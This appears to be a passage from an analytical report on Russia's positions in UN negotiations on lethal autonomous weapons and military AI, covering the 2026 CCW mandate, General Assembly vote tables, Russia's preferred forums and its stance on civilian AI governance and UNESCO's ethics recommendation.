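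Russia's public conduct that Friday was consistent with what Løvold heard about the closed sessions. Reuters reported that Russia repeatedly took the floor with objections and minor amendments, and that Russian and American delegates huddled around the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, as the deadline approached. In the closed sessions, Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 text. Delegates told each other that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Some suspected a two-level game, in which a negotiator cites constraints at home to win concessions abroad. This is hearsay, and the claim may have been true.

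Campaigners perhaps made too much of the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", since a mandate to "elaborate" can still produce a treaty. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states finished that convention in 2024. The word "convention" in that committee's mandate settled the legal status of the result, and the LAWS group's mandate has no equivalent term. Losing "protocol" therefore weakened the LAWS mandate more than losing "negotiate" did. "Protocol" was also dropped earlier in the night, when Russia was far from the only state pushing for the change.

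### How much of this was Russia's doing

Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. In September, Le Poidevin had listed Russia, India and Turkey as supporters of the American view that existing law provides a framework. The United States also presented its plan for five more years of non-binding work to the November conference.

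Press accounts differ on who was to blame for the result. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to the United States, Russia and Israel, while a diplomat cited in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) complained more generally that military powers had imposed many obstacles. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, advocacy groups blamed the obstruction largely on Russia.

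If Russia had stayed silent all week, the agenda would probably have passed on Monday, since the other states named in the dispute opposed Russia's conditions. A mandate for a binding protocol would very likely still have failed, because the United States opposed one and a single objection was enough to block it. The states might have ended up with something like the 2:00 text, to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold mentions only Russian objections to that version, which is some evidence that the United States could have accepted it. The evidence is not strong, because a delegation has no need to object to a text that another is already blocking.

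Some of the weakening also came from governments friendlier to regulation. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Both ideas resemble Friday night's drafts. France and Germany may have been trying to find wording that Moscow and Washington would accept, but their proposals made it easier to drop the word "protocol".

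The sponsors gave way as well. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing, and Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer said publicly: "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." Saying this on the final day showed Brazil's opponents that it would accept almost any text. Russia could apparently wait longer than the sponsors, but a complete collapse would have strengthened the case for moving the talks to a forum where it has no veto, which may be why it accepted any mandate at all.

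Russia was mainly responsible for the lost agenda and the exclusion of observers, and probably for the final changes of wording. It shares responsibility for the lack of a binding mandate, mainly with the United States, and either country could have blocked such a mandate alone.

### Reactions to the outcome

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively, since Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), was also fairly positive.

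Campaigners were much harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said states were putting the problem off for two more years, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement". The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

Nakamitsu has an institutional interest in presenting a UN conference as a success, just as campaigners have an interest in a treaty. The mandates partly support her view. The group's task was to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021, to formulate "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and to elaborate "an instrument" in 2026. Russia accepted each mandate, and the two-year deadline is shorter than the five years the United States wanted. However, moving from "measures" to "an instrument" took five years. States still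 have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and any state party can object again in 2028.

Before the conference opened, some supporters of a treaty were already calling for an alternative to the CCW. Grete Herlofson, the Norwegian Red Cross's secretary-general, thought it very unlikely that Moscow and Washington would accept legal restrictions there, and urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process."

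## Russia in the General Assembly and at UNESCO

The texts that Russia opposed on LAWS and military AI have passed the General Assembly by very large margins. The table gives the number of states in favour, against and abstaining, in that order. The totals for the First Committee and the full Assembly differ slightly because some delegations miss a vote or change their position.

| Text | First Committee | Full Assembly | Russia | Other no votes in the full Assembly |
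|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAWS, 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | No | Belarus, India, Mali |
| LAWS, 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | No | Belarus, North Korea |
| LAWS, 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, United States |
| LAWS, 2026 text | 163 in favour | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Military AI, 79/239 (2024) | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | No | North Korea |
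| Military AI, 80/58 (2025) | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | No | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, United States |

CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Niger as a fifth opponent in the 2023 committee vote. The 2024 LAWS totals come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* for the committee and from the United Nations for the full Assembly. The 2025 totals come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) for the committee and from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for the full Assembly. The 2026 figure is the headline total in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and is presumably for the committee vote. It does not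 show how Russia voted that year or what happened on military AI.

The voting margins have barely changed, but the states voting with Russia have. India opposed the first LAWS resolution but did not oppose the one a year later. In 2024 only Belarus and North Korea voted with Russia on LAWS, and only North Korea did on military AI. The United States changed sides in 2025. It had supported the military AI text in 2024, as *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) points out, but a year later it warned that the same initiative could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. (Klare puts the 2025 committee vote at 166 in favour, three more than Reaching Critical Will does.) China has not joined them. It abstained on LAWS in 2023 and 2025, and it neither opposed nor abstained on the 2025 military AI text when the Assembly adopted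 it.

In December 2025 Russia joined France, the United Kingdom and the United States in voting against a related resolution, which demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The vote mostly divided nuclear powers from other states, so it is poor evidence that Russia is especially hostile to rules on AI.

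### Why Russia says the resolutions undermine Geneva

Russia's complaint is mainly about where the talks happen. In 2023 its delegate told the First Committee that the LAWS draft sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia made the complaint more fully in an explanation of vote that its Foreign Ministry published in November 2024, saying that the sponsors' real aim was to open "a parallel discussion track" in New York on the pretext of including more countries.

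The suspicion had a factual basis, since the 2024 resolution scheduled informal consultations in New York that were open to all UN members. Russia saw no "added value" in them. It argued that the expert group in Geneva already covered the legal, technical and military questions and included the states that develop these weapons. Its most persuasive argument was that a second set of talks would make it harder to bring positions together in the first. A delegation that expects a friendlier text in New York has less reason to compromise in Geneva.

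Russia also objected that the draft's switching between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems" could confuse the search for a common definition in Geneva. It thought the text focused on dangers and ignored the benefits, gave too much weight to ethics and human rights, and set artificial deadlines that prejudged the outcome.

The complaint about terms is fair. Dropping the word "lethal" could extend the term to weapons that damage equipment or injure people without killing them, and a drafter ought to choose between the term with the word and the term without it.

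At least 65 UN members are not parties to the CCW, which answers the pretext charge. Russia replied that the expert group is open to non-parties and that "all interested parties are welcome". But non-parties can only attend and have no part in the consensus, whereas in the Assembly they can vote. Russia also undercut its assurance later that month by demanding limits on observers at the CCW's annual meeting.

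The consultations also did not stop the expert group from agreeing on its report in September 2026. The 2025 resolution even sent states back to Geneva, calling on CCW parties to work towards completing the group's elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Russia could say that those last words are the prejudgement it complained about, but that is an objection to the direction of the Geneva talks, which is different from the claim that New York was taking them over.

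### The June 2026 paper on military AI

Russia's 2025 submission to the Secretary-General on military AI repeated most of its 2024 paper on LAWS, often word for word, but replaced the term LAWS with "weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies". The requirements for a definition and the eight means of human control are nearly the same. Military AI is a broader subject, however, and includes software that sorts intelligence, plans supply routes or suggests targets to a human officer.

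In 2025, the General Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva the following year. Russia voted against the resolution but submitted a June 2026 paper for the consultations. In it, Russia said that it did not object in general to multilateral dialogue, provided that the dialogue was between governments and worked by consensus. It added that non-governmental groups could advise, within their competence and in a "depoliticized" way.

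Russia sorted the possible forums as follows.

| Forum | Russia's position in June 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| UN Disarmament Commission | "Ideally suited" | All UN members belong, and its job is to deliberate |
| Expert group on LAWS | "Optimal platform", to continue after 2026 | Key military powers attend; experience; balance with defence interests |
| Conference on Disarmament | Against | Already deadlocked over its programme of work |
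| New open-ended working group | Against | Cost, and time spent negotiating procedure |
| REAIM summits | "Destructive" | Limited membership; standards that others must then accept |

The positions in the first two rows are hard to reconcile. Russia wants the Commission to avoid anything that the expert group discusses, but it also says that the group's work on military AI goes well beyond LAWS. It never says what would be left for the Commission. Russia also seems to have become more enthusiastic about the Commission since October 2025. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* that month, Vorontsov (2025) called the expert group the best forum and said of the Commission only that Russia did "not object", before suggesting one of the Commission's working groups for further talks. One advantage he named was that the Commission's procedures need no further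 approval. However, the Commission agreed on no recommendations between 1999 and 2017.

The argument about cost is reasonable by itself, because the UN is short of money, but it is harder to reconcile with Russian policy on cybersecurity. In the same speech, Vorontsov took pride that Russia had initiated an open-ended working group on that subject. He praised its four consensus reports, welcomed the permanent body that will succeed it, and wanted that body to discuss legally binding agreements. So Russia is willing to support a new UN forum, and new international law for a new technology, when it likes the subject and the forum works by consensus.

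#### "Responsible" use

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in 2024. Both ended in non-binding texts. Russia objects to the word "responsible" because, it argues, a few leading countries would decide whose use of AI is responsible and by what criteria, leaving themselves free to act while holding back countries they consider undesirable. Vorontsov added that the summits would present everyone else with arrangements made "behind closed doors" for formal approval. He also complained of biased reports from expert bodies set up under the same formula, probably meaning the commission that the Dutch government launched after the first summit.

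#### Human rights and explainability

Russia wants human rights law kept out of the discussion because states disagree about how it interacts with IHL in wartime. The disagreement is mostly about details. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the right to life continues to apply in war, and that IHL determines when a killing in combat is arbitrary. There is also a practical reason to include human rights law: armed forces may use AI at a border or against a riot, where there may be no armed conflict and so IHL would not apply.

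The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* affirms in its second paragraph that international human rights law applies to autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will records a separate vote on that paragraph in the full Assembly, with 147 in favour, none against and nine abstentions. Russia, which the year before had abstained on the paragraphs it did not reject, probably abstained again. It was evidently more willing to argue against discussing human rights law than to vote against the statement that the law applies.

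Explainability means that people can find out why a system produced a particular result. Russia rejects the term, along with "reliability" and "traceability", as subjective and non-legal. It has a point about explainability, because engineers have no agreed test for whether they have explained a large neural network's output, and a treaty that required explainability would be hard to enforce. But Russia itself uses the term "reliability". The June paper lists it among the advantages of military AI and puts "increasing reliability and fault tolerance" first among its methods of human control. And if nobody can explain why a system picks one vehicle over another, the official who orders an attack will struggle to show the knowledge of the system that Russia requires them to have.

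Russia's agenda still includes definitions, the application of existing law, autonomy in the use of force, systems that support combat decisions, data management, and voluntary transparency. Russia also wants poorer countries to have equal access to AI, without discriminatory export controls. It refuses to discuss international help for national regulation of private companies, and would leave that regulation to each state.

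### Preventing rules, or preventing other people's rules

Supporters of a treaty see this as obstruction. Russia rejects new prohibitions as premature until states agree on terms, opposes most of the forums where they might reach agreement, and insists on consensus in the rest. Russia replies that it is stopping a small group from writing the rules for everyone.

The reply is a good one against the REAIM summits. The organisers did not invite Russia to the first summit, and no government likes to be given standards written without it. Vorontsov was also partly right about the route from the summits to the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, spoke for the military AI draft in the First Committee in 2025.

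The reply fails once the draft reaches the Assembly, where any member can propose amendments, ask for a vote on a single paragraph, or vote no. Russia did some of this, and 167 states still voted for the text. That is too many governments to call a narrow circle, even if two of them wrote the draft. Automated Decision Research also counted more than 70 states that supported the expert group's text in Geneva, the forum Russia prefers, where Russian diplomats were present throughout.

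In the June paper, Russia also wants the topics for any dialogue to come from instruments "supported by all States". It excludes the Assembly's resolutions on LAWS and military AI because some countries, including Russia each time, voted against them. By this test, a single no vote in the Assembly, where Russia has no veto, would keep a subject off the agenda in every other forum.

Russia may still accept some rules. It accepted the eleven guiding principles in 2019, and its own list of ways to reduce risk is fairly concrete: continuous monitoring by an operator, an emergency stop, tests in realistic conditions, and measures to keep the weapons from non-state groups. Other states could build a decent non-binding text from that list. However, Russia presents these measures as optional for each state, and in 2025 it was still calling even talks on "rules of behaviour" premature. On weapons,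 the charge of obstruction is therefore mostly right, though Russia cannot stop willing states from making a treaty among themselves.

### Civilian AI: from quiet consent to a Russian draft

Russia has behaved quite differently when the subject is AI for health, education or economic growth, and it let two General Assembly resolutions in this area pass in 2024. The Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265, was an American initiative on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development. Members adopted it by consensus on 21 March, as China News Service reported. In July they adopted 78/311, a Chinese text on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, also by consensus.

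Russia's consent is weak evidence that it agreed with either resolution. A Russian objection would not have stopped them, since the sponsors could have called a vote and won it easily. Both texts covered only non-military AI and were non-binding, so Russia gave up very little by consenting.

The Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, includes an annex called the Global Digital Compact, which sets out common aims for digital technology and promised two new UN bodies on AI. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment saying that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. In the June 2026 paper, Russia recalls that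 "a number of countries", of which it was one, distanced themselves from such documents.

The dispute was more about sovereignty than AI. Russia wants governments to make digital policy and to decide how far companies and campaigners may take part. Vorontsov praised the new cybersecurity body for working this way.

Russia nonetheless came to accept the two bodies promised in the Compact, which the Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess AI's capabilities and risks. The other is a global dialogue, where governments and others meet regularly to discuss AI governance. Neither can make rules, and the panel's remit excludes military AI. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

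By November 2026 Russia was presenting itself as a champion of the panel and the dialogue. It introduced a draft in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, supporting both and affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft still needed the full Assembly's approval.

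In *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy permanent representative in New York, presented the vote as a win over Western opposition. According to Vesti, he told Russian media that the draft treats AI as a technology for all and that its supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few countries and corporations. Cuba made a similar case in the committee, saying developing countries needed a real part in setting the rules.

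Among the draft's opponents, the United States said it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural. Some states that did not oppose the draft also had reservations. Mexico voted yes but called for respect for the existing mandates of the panel and dialogue, and Zambia abstained because there was no secure funding for poorer countries to take part in the next dialogue. Forty-seven states abstained, so the vote did not divide neatly between Western and non-Western states.

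The United Kingdom pointed out that the vote on Russia's draft proved a lack of consensus, and Russia had to insist that the draft did not duplicate existing processes. Russia routinely makes both complaints about the LAWS resolutions. Its draft won fewer than half as many yes votes as the 2025 resolution on LAWS, and it would fail the test of support by all states that Russia had set for military AI five months earlier. Russia could answer that weapons affect national security and therefore need consensus in a way that development policy does not. That position is coherent, but it means that Russia's attachment to consensus depends on the subject, and perhaps on which side is winning the vote.

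### UNESCO's recommendation on ethics

UNESCO's member states, including Russia, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by consensus in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time. Maxim Fedorov, a Russian scientist then at the Skoltech institute near Moscow, was one of the 24 experts who prepared the first draft in 2020. The experts served in a personal capacity, so his role is little evidence of the government's views. Governments then reviewed the text in the spring and summer of 2021. To judge how far Moscow agreed with the recommendation, one would need Russia's interventions in those sessions and any reports it made to UNESCO on carrying out the recommendation.

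The UNESCO recommendation is based on human rights and human dignity, and it includes a principle on transparency and explainability. It also says that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. These provisions are surprising next to Russia's papers on military AI, since in June 2026 Russia called it inappropriate even to bring explainability or human dignity into talks on the subject.

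Russia can partly reconcile its support for UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics with its position on autonomous weapons. It can say that a text on civilian ethics was never meant to govern weapons, and a recommendation leaves each government to decide how to apply it, as Russia prefers. But joining the consensus in Paris weakens Russia's argument in New York and Geneva that explainability is too subjective for states to work with, because the UNESCO text uses that concept.
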